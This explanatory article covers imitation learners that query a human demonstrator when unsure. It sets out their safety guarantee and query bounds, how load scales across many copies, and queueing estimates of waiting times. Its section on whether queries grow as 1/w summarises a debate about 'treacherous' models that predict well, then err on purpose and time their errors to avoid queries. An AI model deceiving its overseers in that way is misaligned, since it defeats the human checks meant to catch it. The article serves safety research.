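# Many copies of an AI imitator sharing one human demonstrator: waiting times, late answers and query thresholds

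## How an imitator asks its demonstrator for help, and what changes with many copies

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by copying the choices of a person, the demonstrator, who already knows how. Most imitators learn from a fixed set of recorded choices and then act alone. In a smaller family of designs, the demonstrator stays available. When the imitator cannot predict what the demonstrator would do, it sends a query, which is a request for the demonstrator to choose the next action. The imitator also learns from that choice.

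Such designs are attractive mostly for safety reasons. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. An imitator that asks when unsure should also stay closer to its human's behavior than one that guesses. Answering takes the human's time, but the demand from a single imitator looks manageable. However, an operator can start ten thousand copies of the imitator for the cost of the computers, while nobody can copy the demonstrator. The number of copies, N, that one person can serve depends first of all on the rule by which an imitator decides to ask.

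### Why an unsure imitator should ask

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that an imitator trained only on recordings has to act even in situations where the recordings carry no information about the right choice, and that its performance can then degrade without limit. Errors compound because actions lead to new situations. A car that drifts a little nearer the kerb than its demonstrator ever drove is already in a situation the recordings do not cover, and its next choice is likely to be worse.

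*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews the earlier theory. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, the bound on its errors in the situations it reaches by itself is T²ε, where T is the length of the task, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. Later methods improved on this, but all the proofs before 2022 assumed a world that restarts, such as a driving program that gets a new car after each crash. Much real work has no restart. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients and can't restart the relationship after a bad message.

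A learner cannot safely rely on trial and error when some errors are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can learn both safely and effectively in such a world if it can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations.

A less obvious reason to ask arises when a careful statistical imitator weighs many theories of the demonstrator and acts on the weighted average. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in an unfamiliar situation, this average must give real probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because the imitator knows too little to rule them out. The imitator will eventually take one of these actions. A rule for asking should assign that share of the probability to asking the demonstrator instead.

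### The query rule

The rule of Cohen and colleagues does this in four steps, which the imitator repeats at every decision.

The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action available to the demonstrator, given everything that has happened so far. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. Each model starts with a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. One example in the paper is the set of all computer programs that compute such probabilities in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs.

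1. *Weigh the models by past answers.* The imitator multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to each answer the demonstrator has actually given, then rescales so that the weights again sum to one. The result is the posterior. Only answers count. The imitator's own actions carry no news about the demonstrator, so they leave the weights alone.

2. *Pick the top set.* The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. In symbols, the model in nth place stays if w_n ≥ alpha × (w_1 + … + w_n). The number alpha, which lies between 0 and 1, is the query threshold. At most 1/alpha models can pass, so an alpha of 0.05 admits twenty at the very most.

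3. *Take the lowest probability.* For each action, the imitator looks up the probability that every model in the top set gives it, and adopts the smallest.

4. *Query with what is left.* If the models disagree, these smallest values add up to less than one. The imitator takes each action with its smallest value as the probability, and with the leftover probability it queries.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the work, summarizes this as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities. A demonstrator who picks at random does not cause queries just by doing so, because the imitator queries when it is ignorant of her habits, and it can know how often she picks each option. Suppose every model in the top set assigns probability one half to each of two restaurants. The lowest probabilities are then also one half each, which leaves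 no probability for a query, and the imitator picks a restaurant at random itself.

### A case with three models and two actions

In a simple example, a clerk approves or refuses refund requests, and each model's probabilities for the two actions are the same for every request.

| Model | Weight now | Chance of "approve" | Chance of "refuse" | Weight after the clerk answers "approve" once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
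| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 |

With alpha at 0.05, model C, which ranks last, needs a weight of at least 0.05 × (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.05. Its weight is 0.10, so it stays, as do A and B. The lowest probability for "approve" is 0.2, from C, and the lowest for "refuse" is 0.1, from A. The imitator therefore approves with probability 0.2, refuses with probability 0.1 and queries the demonstrator with the remaining 0.7. An imitator that averaged the models would have approved with probability 0.8, refused with 0.2 and never queried.

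Now suppose the imitator queries and the clerk approves. The imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to "approve", then rescales the weights to get those in the last column. Model C's weight is now 0.025, which is below 0.05, so only A and B remain in the top set. The lowest values become 0.8 and 0.1, and the query probability drops from 0.7 to 0.1 after a single answer.

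If alpha had been 0.01, C would still have been above the threshold after the same answer, and the imitator would have kept querying with probability 0.7 until the clerk approved a second time. A smaller alpha therefore makes the imitator more cautious, so it queries more.

The more cautious threshold helps if C was the true model all along. Such a clerk approves one request in five, so the answer was unlucky but not surprising. Under the looser threshold, the imitator now itself approves at least 80% of requests, where the clerk would approve 20%. It can recover, because C keeps a small weight and a single refusal from the clerk would return C to the top set. But the imitator now asks only one time in ten, so it will approve many requests before a refusal corrects it.

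### The guarantee, and the assumption under it

The safety of the rule thus turns on whether the true model ever drops out. Cohen and colleagues prove that it probably does not. If w is the prior weight of the true model, then

probability that the true model is in the top set at every step, for ever ≥ 1 − alpha/w.

In the refund case with C as the truth, w is 0.1. An alpha of 0.05 gives a guarantee of only 50%, consistent with how easily C fell out, while an alpha of 0.001 gives 99%. The paper recommends setting alpha a few orders of magnitude below w.

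The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true model. In the refund case, if C is the true model, this number starts at 1/0.10 = 10. If the clerk approves, C's weight falls to 0.025 and the number rises to 40. If she refuses, C's weight grows to 0.4 and the number falls to 2.5. A clerk who follows C approves with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.8, so the average after one answer is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 10, the same as at the start. In general the average never rises, whatever the models are. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w and does not rise on average has at most a chance of alpha/w of ever reaching 1/alpha. As long as the number stays below 1/alpha, the true model's weight stays above alpha. This is always enough to keep the model in the top set, because the weight required is alpha times a sum that cannot exceed one.

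The imitator gives each action the smallest probability that any model in its set assigns to it. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is therefore never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action, and it will never choose one that the demonstrator would never take.

This holds for the actions the imitator chooses by itself. The total probability of an action, including the times the demonstrator picks it after a query, can be somewhat higher. If A is the true model in the refund case, the clerk refuses with probability 0.1. The imitator refuses by itself with probability 0.1, and queries lead to a refusal with probability 0.7 × 0.1, which makes 0.17 in all. Cohen and colleagues show that the total is never more than the demonstrator's own probability multiplied by one plus the query probability, here 1.7. They also prove that queries become rare over time,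 so this factor shrinks towards one. From this they derive their main result, that an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This last bound is weak, because it loosens as the number of steps grows and tightens only slowly as the event gets rarer.

All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true model is on the list. If it is not, w is zero and there is no guarantee. A long enough list makes the assumption easier to meet. A model may depend on the whole history, so the list can include people who tire or change their minds, and the forum post notes that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Still, Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption often cannot be met in practice, and that a computed model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think a close approximation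 on the list would plausibly do nearly as well, but they do not prove it. They also cannot offer general guidance on estimating w, which is needed to set alpha. For a human demonstrator, 1 − alpha/w is therefore better treated as a reason to keep alpha very small than as a measured level of safety.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on a toy problem in which the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator tells a restaurant team whether it should have each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes, and a look that suits Instagram. She decides intuitively, and for each client and feature she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible values for each of the twelve unknown probabilities, there are 531,441 models of the demonstrator.

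Each client keeps track of the recommendations so far and quits if some other pattern of tastes explains them more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a starred restaurant will quit after a single recommendation without a star.

With alpha at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried about 487 times (plus or minus 53) in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. The threshold was extremely strict, with alpha/w at about five in a billion if all the models start with equal weight. At step 1,000, for example, models in the top set gave the second client probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one combination of features, and the imitator used 0.11.

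The imitator does save the demonstrator work, but less than it first appears, because on most steps no client wants anything and every model predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing. Requests come on three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times in a run, so the imitator passed roughly 4% of them to the demonstrator and handled the rest. The toy world also favors the method, because the true model is on the list by construction and the demonstrator always answers at once.

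### From one copy to many

Some groups of AI agents are already very large. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents on that problem sent 2.7 million messages. They were not the imitators described here and had no demonstrator to ask. But if one message in a thousand had been a question for a person, that person would have received about 30 questions an hour for three and a half days.

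The theorem does not model such a queue. It covers a single sequence of decisions, each made by either the imitator or the demonstrator, and the posterior already includes every earlier answer when the next decision comes. A query counts as one step whether the demonstrator takes two seconds or two days to answer.

The guarantee extends to N copies if all their decisions are treated as a single sequence, in the order they happen, with one shared posterior, and if each answer arrives before any copy makes its next decision. This last condition is easy to meet with one copy, but with 10,000, every copy must stop whenever one of them asks. If the others continue, they act on posterior weights that don't yet include the answer, and the theorem as proved does not cover them.

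Alternatively, each copy could have its own posterior. The guarantee would then hold for each copy separately, but the chances of failure would add up. If alpha/w is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies ever loses the true model could be as high as one in a hundred. Each copy would also learn only from the answers to its own queries, which wastes most of the demonstrator's answers. A shared posterior keeps the chance of failure at one in a million, though a failure would affect every copy at once. Sharing seems better when the demonstrator is scarce, and it is also the arrangement in which the timing of answers matters most.

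Delay also affects a condition needed for the result about unlikely events, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The world must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator's choices must not depend on which earlier decisions came to her as queries. A queue makes both requirements harder to meet. A client who waits two hours for the demonstrator's recommendation is not in the same position as one who gets the same recommendation from the imitator at once, and a person answering her four-hundredth question of the day may not choose as she would have on her first. Neither problem affects the 1 − alpha/w guarantee itself, but both weaken the conclusions one can draw from it about what will happen while some copies are blocked.

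No deployed system runs this exact rule, so we have no direct experience of how much this matters. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the rule as intractable, calls finding a workable approximation an open question, and notes that nobody trains leading language models in a way that reflects the idea. It suggests that a modest collection of trained models might stand in for the top set, but is hesitant to endorse this where an error could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all relevant possibilities.

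*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that is more practical because it takes little enough computation to run. It picks one of a fixed number of models at random and draws a candidate output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the few lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all the models. After a set number of rejected draws, the system abstains. It never sends the question to a person, so it provides no data on how long a person would take to answer. Evidence on what happens when many machines share a few humans has to come from elsewhere, chiefly queueing theory, experiments with robot fleets and the companies that run driverless taxis.

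## Forecasting how many queries the copies will send

The number of copies one demonstrator can serve depends on how often the copies send queries. Theory gives an upper limit on the number of queries from a single imitator, and under some conditions the limit extends to many copies that share a posterior. This limit is far too high to plan with, so the forecast has to come from measurement. An operator can still use the theory to judge how the number of queries might change as they add copies, and what could go wrong when extrapolating from a small trial.

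### The limit for a single imitator

Cohen and colleagues prove that queries become rare by limiting the cubes of the query probabilities. Let θ be the query probability at a given step. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps, for ever ≤ B, where B = |A| × alpha⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of available actions and w is again the prior weight of the true model. The refund clerk has two actions, so with alpha at 0.05 and w at 0.1, B is 2 × 8,000 × 252, or about four million.

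Because the sum is finite, the query probability cannot stay above any fixed level forever. A step with θ at 10% adds 0.001 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1,000 × B. But the queries need not stop. Suppose θ fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of the step. The cubes of θ would add up to only about 2.6, however long the imitator ran. Yet the expected number of queries would be about 200 in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million, and would keep growing indefinitely. The limit on the sum also doesn't restrict when the queries come, so the query probability can stay near zero for a year and jump to one when an unfamiliar kind of case arrives.

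The limit is on θ³ because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ. If it saw the choice at every step, Cohen and colleagues show that the squared errors of a weighted average of the few best models would add up to at most 6/w + 3. A model in the top set makes up at least a share alpha of that average, so its own squared errors can be larger by a factor of about 1/alpha². The set can contain up to 1/alpha models, which brings the factor to 1/alpha³. Since θ measures how far the top models disagree, this limits the sum of θ². When the imitator sees choices only at queries, each θ² counts with weight θ, which gives the limit on θ³.

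Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on alpha unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could improve it. The safety guarantee is meaningful only if alpha is smaller than w, so B grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

### From cubes to a number of queries

The expected number of queries in T steps is the expected sum of θ over those steps. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of powers, links this to the cubes: the sum of T nonnegative numbers is at most T^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of their cubes. (The two sides are equal when all the numbers are the same.) The average of a cube root is also never more than the cube root of the average. Together these give

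expected queries in T steps ≤ T^(2/3) × B^(1/3).

Cohen and colleagues derive the same inequality inside the proof of another theorem. Dividing by T shows that the average share of steps with a query is at most (B/T)^(1/3). Halving this bound takes eight times as many decisions.

An imitator can't query more than T times in T steps, so the formula's limit is informative only when it is below T, which requires T to be larger than B. Even the refund clerk, with three models and a loose threshold, would have to handle more than four million decisions before the limit could be informative.

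### Many copies with one posterior

The theorem puts no condition on the world in which the imitator acts. Successive situations can come from anywhere, including from the work of N copies in turn. If each copy makes t decisions and the system puts them all in one sequence, then T = N × t, and

total expected queries ≤ N^(2/3) × t^(2/3) × B^(1/3).

The limit per copy is the total divided by N, so it falls as N^(−1/3). This result follows from Cohen and colleagues' theorem by a short derivation, but they do not state it for copies, and nobody has tested it on a real system. The table shows how the limits change with N, taking the limit for one copy as 1.

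| Copies | Total, shared posterior | Per copy, shared posterior | Total, separate posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 100 | 22 | 0.22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 0.046 | 10,000 |

Like the safety guarantee, the derivation fails if answers arrive late, and also if two copies decide at the same moment.

It also needs the list of models to include a true model of how the demonstrator responds to the interleaved record, which mixes the cases of all the copies. If her answer to a copy depends only on that copy's case, the true model has to identify which parts of the record belong to that case. It also has to capture any effect that what she tells one copy in the morning has on what she tells another in the afternoon.

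A further condition is that w must not shrink as N grows. If all the copies work for the travel agency's three clients, there are still 531,441 models. But if each copy has its own three clients, with unrelated tastes, there are 531,441^N models, so the prior weight of the true one becomes tiny and B becomes very large. Answers about one copy's clients then don't help with another's, and one should expect queries to grow at least in proportion to N. The saving from a shared posterior therefore depends on how much the copies' work has in common.

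Copies with separate posteriors lose the saving even when their work is identical. Each starts from scratch, so N copies with similar work send N times as many queries as one. This applies to both the actual expected number and the upper limit.

### How far the limit is from the truth

In the travel agency simulation, the imitator sent about 487 queries in a run of 32,768 steps, which had room for at most 32,768 queries. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit allows about 6 × 10¹⁹. The simulation had 17 actions (doing nothing, plus 16 combinations of four yes-or-no features), and alpha was 10⁻¹⁴. With equal weights, 24/w + 12 is about 12.8 million and B is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit is the cube root of B, about 6 × 10¹⁶, multiplied by T^(2/3), which is 1,024.

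A rough calculation from the details of the problem comes much closer. The slowest thing to learn about a client is whether the demonstrator says yes to some feature with probability 1/3 or 2/3. Each answer doubles the odds of one value against the other, and on average two answers in three favor the true value, so three answers give a net gain of about one doubling. The imitator keeps considering the wrong value until it is about 10¹⁴ times less likely than the true one, which takes 46.5 doublings, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for three clients. The actual number should be somewhat higher, because a client can have several such features and the queries continue until the imitator has settled the last of them.

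In this problem, the number of queries seems to grow with the logarithm of 1/alpha, whereas the upper limit grows with 1/alpha. The calculation also suggests that the imitator had little left to learn by the end of a run. If so, 10,000 copies that shared a posterior and served the same three clients would need not many more than 487 queries in total. With separate posteriors, they would send almost five million.

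However, many copies send their queries in a much shorter time than a single copy would. At one step a minute, a single copy takes almost 23 days to complete 32,768 steps. A thousand copies would together complete that many in 33 minutes if the demonstrator could answer instantly. She would then face nearly 500 questions in about half an hour instead of over three weeks.

### Can the number of queries really grow as 1/w?

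For the travel agency, the gap between 487 and 6 × 10¹⁹ probably comes from the proof. But in some problems, any safe rule requires an enormous number of questions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

Suppose there are M models of equal weight, one true and the rest bad, and M decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true model disagrees. On each of the others, a single bad model predicts a wrong action, and all the rest predict the right one. Every decision therefore splits the models one against M − 1, so the imitator can't tell which disagreement matters and has to query all M times. The true model has weight w = 1/M, so the number of queries is 1/w, even though the demonstrator is perfectly predictable.

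Christiano expected w to be so small for a realistic model of a person that 1/w queries might well be unacceptable. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, accepted the conclusion and added that the bound he had proved was even worse.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied with a sketch of a rule that makes fewer queries. It assumes that there are two actions, that every model predicts a definite action, that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and that the bad models together have a weight of at most ε. The rule first discards all models with a weight below δ. At each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the models that have made no wrong prediction so far, separately for each action. If one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, the bad models cannot account for the difference, so the imitator takes that action. It also acts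 if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise it queries the demonstrator.

Each query at first removes about half of the remaining weight, because the two sides were nearly equal. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is down to about ε. From then on a query may remove only a single model, but each has a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ are left. The total is about

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

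With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.0001, this comes to about 20 queries, compared with 10,000 for 1/δ. In Christiano's hard case, nearly all the weight is on bad models, so ε is close to one and the count is about 1/δ.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a predictable demonstrator. For a demonstrator who picks at random, he guessed that the number would grow as ε²/δ², since a bad model could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making a false prediction. His main doubt was whether ε/δ is small. A treacherous model predicts well until a false prediction would serve its purposes. If an honest model of a person takes 100 more bits to write down than a treacherous one, ε/δ is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

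Cohen replied, in the same discussion in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that the hard case does not realistically describe how learning starts. Most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the true model would probably have predicted something else. As long as this continues, each answer removes a large part of the wrong weight, and queries grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen was not convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does, the remaining wrong models are treacherous ones, which predict well and err on purpose, and the number of further queries grows in proportion to their weight relative to that of the true model. He did not find this very bad because he expected the ratio to be modest. A treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart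 from it, which should make it longer than an honest one.

Christiano objected that a program containing another is not always longer, since it may generate the inner program from a shorter description. He also thought that a competent treacherous model would err very rarely and would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to query the demonstrator. Cohen answered that some moments are much better for treachery than others, so the models would tend to act at the same times, and a single query could then expose many of them. Neither had a proof, and they did not reach agreement.

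A trial run can show how fast queries decline during Cohen's first phase, and the travel agency case suggests that the decline can be quick. For the second phase, a trial run cannot show how many models will err only once, years from now, because until then they predict the same actions as the true model. A forecast from measured rates therefore leaves ε/δ unknown. A shared posterior helps because one answer can remove a model that makes an outright false prediction for all the copies, whereas copies with separate posteriors would each need their own answer.

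Cohen also remarked that he thinks about what long-run share of steps an operator would let the imitator query on, rather than the total number of queries. This seems the better measure for one imitator. With many copies, a small share can still be a heavy load. If 10,000 copies each make one decision a minute and query on 0.1% of them, the demonstrator receives ten questions a minute.

### Guarantees for other designs that ask for help

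Later work derives different growth rates from different assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to avoid irreparable mistakes about as well as a mentor, who corresponds to the demonstrator. The paper first shows that if the mentor's policy can be anything, an agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no answer in most sections and has to guess there.

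Their positive result has an agent that follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks when the current one is too far from those in which the mentor gave a relevant answer. If n numbers describe each situation, the expected queries grow no faster than about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). This requires that:

- the mentor has a fixed policy and always picks the same action in the same situation;
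- an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones;
- the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, in one of two technical senses, the weaker of which also requires that the situations are not too concentrated on a few points.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues lower the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2) under similar assumptions, and also guarantee that the agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The exponent is 0.75 when n = 1 and about 0.95 when n = 10. They concede that the growth is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the agent needs answers throughout a space of many dimensions. They expect that starting with recorded choices could improve this significantly. If copies shared their answers under the same conditions as before, doubling their number would multiply the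 limit by about 1.94 at n = 10, so sharing would reduce the number of queries very little. The agent needs a perfect measure of how far apart two situations are, which nobody has for realistic work.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, find a much better dependence on w, but for an agent that maximizes reward instead of imitating. The agent considers it possible that any unfamiliar event will bring a large penalty, L. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls below a fixed level. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps with such a handover is at most

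L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true model of the environment and γ, the discount factor, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A logarithm has taken the place of the power of 1/w. However, L has to double for each extra bit in the description of the event that the agent should avoid, so the constant can be very large. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and w at one in a million, it is about 1.4 million steps.

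This agent also hands control to the mentor at random to explore, and the total length of these stints grows as T^(2/3) × log T. At step t, a stint begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ at 0.99, the mentor would still be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step. An operator can work out this part of the demand in advance. But the agent is not computable, and its guarantee assumes that the true environment is on its list, so these numbers are of little use for forecasting an imitator's queries.

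Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, does without a mentor because relying on one can be "costly or impractical at scale". The agent can abstain instead of asking. This works when situations come from a fixed distribution and are not too often far from familiar ones, but if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn.

### Measuring the query rate in a pilot

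None of these results gives an estimate of query volume that an operator could use to plan staffing. The operator could instead run a pilot in which a few copies do real work with the list of models, query threshold and arrangements for sharing answers planned for later use. The pilot should also have the same mix of cases, since rare kinds of case may cause most of the queries.

The pilot should record the query probability at every decision as well as the queries. The rule already computes this probability, and its sum over all decisions estimates the expected number of queries with less noise than counting the queries does. If a copy makes 1,000 decisions with θ at 0.1, the expected number is exactly 100, but the count will often be anywhere from 90 to 110.

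The pilot should also record how long each copy works, excluding the time it spends blocked. A blocked copy cannot send another query, so including that time would underestimate demand. Total working time divided by the number of queries gives the running time, Z, which is the average time a copy works between queries.

To find out how queries grow with the number of copies, N, the operator can run groups of different sizes from the same starting posterior. Suppose that 4 copies working 100 hours each send 400 queries in total, and 16 copies working the same hours send 1,000. Four times as many copies send 2.5 times as many queries, so the total grows roughly as N^0.66. If this continues, 256 copies, which is two more fourfold increases, will send 1,000 × 2.5² = 6,250 queries. Growth in proportion to N would give 16,000. An exponent close to one would suggest that the copies gain little from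 each other's answers, either because their work differs too much or because the answers arrive too late to help.

A single run per group is not enough to forecast the number of queries. In the travel agency simulation, the number varied by about 53 around its average of 487. Independent queries at a low, steady rate would vary by only about 22, the square root of 487. Runs differ more than this because a lucky or unlucky series of early answers can change how long the imitator keeps asking.

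The start of a run also needs to be forecast separately, because a new imitator asks about nearly everything. Cohen and colleagues suggest an initial period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, after which the posterior serves as the new prior. If each answer halved the weight on wrong models, 20 answers could raise a very small w by a factor of about a million. The gain would be slight if each wrong model erred only once, as in Christiano's hard case. With many copies, the operator can train one imitator this way and start all the others from its posterior, so that the heaviest demand comes before there are many copies waiting for answers. The forecast should then use the query rate from after this training. A new product or group of clients needs a new pilot, since the old rate is a poor guide to unfamiliar work.

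Any pilot will miss some kinds of case. By a standard estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the share of future cases that will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases so far. If 40 kinds of refund request came up exactly once among 20,000 requests, about 0.2% of the next requests will be of a new kind. If 10,000 copies each handle 500 requests a day, that is up to 10,000 such requests on the first day. There would be fewer queries if one answer settled a kind of request for all the copies.

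The method is worth testing before anyone relies on it, for example by forecasting the last quarter of the pilot from the first three. The demonstrator should then receive the forecast in queries per hour, for both the average hour and the busiest. In the example above, the running time rises from 1.6 hours with 16 copies to 4.1 hours with 256, because each copy asks less often. The demonstrator's load still rises from 10 queries an hour to about 63, which leaves her less than a minute for each.

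## Calculating waiting times and the number of blocked copies

A demonstrator who needs five minutes for each answer can give 12 answers an hour. The 256 copies in the last forecast would send her about 63 queries an hour if none were waiting. But each copy stops after sending a query until the answer arrives, so the number of working copies falls until they send only 12 queries an hour. The backlog then stops growing, with about 49 of the 256 copies working, and a copy waits about 17 hours for each answer.

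An operator can work out such figures in advance from the number of copies, N, the running time, Z, and the answering time, S.

### Little's law and the saturation point

Under Little's law, the average number of things in a system equals the average rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time each one stays. This holds for almost any system, as long as the number inside does not grow forever. If 12 queries an hour reach the demonstrator and each waits an average of half an hour for its answer, the average backlog is six queries. The law applies whatever order she answers them in and however irregularly they arrive.

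Let R be the response time, which is the average time from sending a query to receiving the answer. A copy works for Z and then stays blocked for R, so N copies together send N/(Z + R) queries per minute. Jain (2010) uses the same relation for people who share a computer, where Z is the time a person thinks between requests. Little's law then gives

blocked copies = N × R/(Z + R)

working copies = N × Z/(Z + R).

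The demonstrator cannot finish more than one query every S minutes, so N/(Z + R) is at most 1/S. Rearranged, this means that R is at least N × S − Z. R is also at least S, since even a query that never waits takes that long to answer. With few copies, S is the larger of these two minimums, and with many copies it is N × S − Z. They are equal when

N = (Z + S)/S,

which is the saturation point. Multiplying the highest possible query rate, 1/S, by the running time gives the largest average number of copies that can be at work, Z/S.

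Suppose a copy works for 60 minutes between queries and the demonstrator takes five minutes to answer. The saturation point is then 65/5 = 13 copies, and at most 60/5 = 12 can be working. If every run lasted exactly 60 minutes, every answer took exactly five, and the 13 copies had staggered starts, 12 would be working at any moment while the demonstrator answered the thirteenth, and none would wait in line. Adding a fourteenth copy would make copies wait without increasing the number working.

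*Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, recommends such limits because they take very little computation and hold for a wide class of systems. But they are only limits, and because real runs and answers vary in length, copies delay each other before the saturation point.

### The finite-source queue

The best-known queueing formula is for an open queue, where customers come from a crowd so large that the length of the line does not affect the arrival rate. If the times are random in the way described below, the response time is S/(1 − query rate × S). With S = 5 minutes and ten copies that each send one query an hour, the response time would be 5/(1 − 10/12) = 30 minutes. With 12 or more copies, the formula predicts that the wait grows forever.

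Both predictions are too pessimistic for copies that stop when they ask. If three of the ten copies are blocked, only seven can send a query. The right model is a finite-source queue, in which customers come from a limited population and return to it after service (Jaiswal, 1966). Its simplest use is the machine interference problem, where one repairer looks after several machines that occasionally break down. Here the running machines are the working copies, the broken machines are the blocked copies, and the repairer is the demonstrator.

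*Basic Queueing Theory* (Sztrik, 2016) gives the formulas for machines that fail independently and are repaired in the order they fail. The formulas assume that running and repair times are exponential, which means that the chance of a run or repair ending in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted. This suits running times well, because a copy that queries with the same small probability at every decision has almost exactly exponential running times. Exponential answering times mean that most answers are quick and a few take much longer than average.

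Let p be the share of time in which the demonstrator has nothing to answer, and U = 1 − p the share in which she is busy. Then

1/p = 1 + N(S/Z) + N(N − 1)(S/Z)² + … + N!(S/Z)^N

working copies = U × Z/S

R = N × S/U − Z.

A spreadsheet can reach the same results without the long sum, by adding one copy at a time. Let K(N) be the average number of blocked copies out of N, with K(0) = 0. Then

R(N) = S × (1 + K(N − 1))

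K(N) = N × R(N)/(Z + R(N)).

The first line holds because a copy that sends a query finds, on average, the backlog that the other N − 1 copies would produce by themselves. The demonstrator takes an average of S to answer each query in that backlog and another S to answer the new one. With exponential answering times, the query she has already begun also takes an average of S more, because the time left on it does not depend on the time already spent. The second line is Little's law again.

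Waits are not necessarily short when the repairer is often idle. In Sztrik's example, six machines run for 40 hours on average and take four hours to repair. The repairer is idle 48% of the time, yet a broken machine is out of use for about six and a half hours, because it sometimes has to wait while another is repaired.

### Thirteen copies and a hundred copies

In the main example, with Z = 60 and S = 5, a single copy has a response time of five minutes and spends 5/65 = 0.077 of its time blocked. With two copies, the response time is 5 × 1.077 = 5.4 minutes, and 0.165 copies are blocked on average. Repeating the calculation up to 13 copies gives a response time of 16.9 minutes, with an average of 10.1 copies working and 2.9 blocked.

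So at the saturation point, random variation blocks about two of the 12 copies that could have been working. The demonstrator is busy 85% of the time. Query times also vary a good deal around the average. By Sztrik's formula for their distribution, about one query in six takes more than half an hour.

With 100 copies, the demonstrator is almost never idle, so the response time R is 100 × 5 − 60 = 440 minutes. Twelve copies are working and 88 are blocked. Each additional copy adds five minutes to R. With 10,000 copies, still only 12 would be working, and a copy would wait almost 35 days for an answer, even if the demonstrator never took a break.

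The table gives the averages for three answering times, all with Z at 60 minutes. The saturation points are 61, 13 and 5 copies.

| Copies | S = 1: working | S = 1: R in minutes | S = 5: working | S = 5: R in minutes | S = 15: working | S = 15: R in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 34 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 91 |
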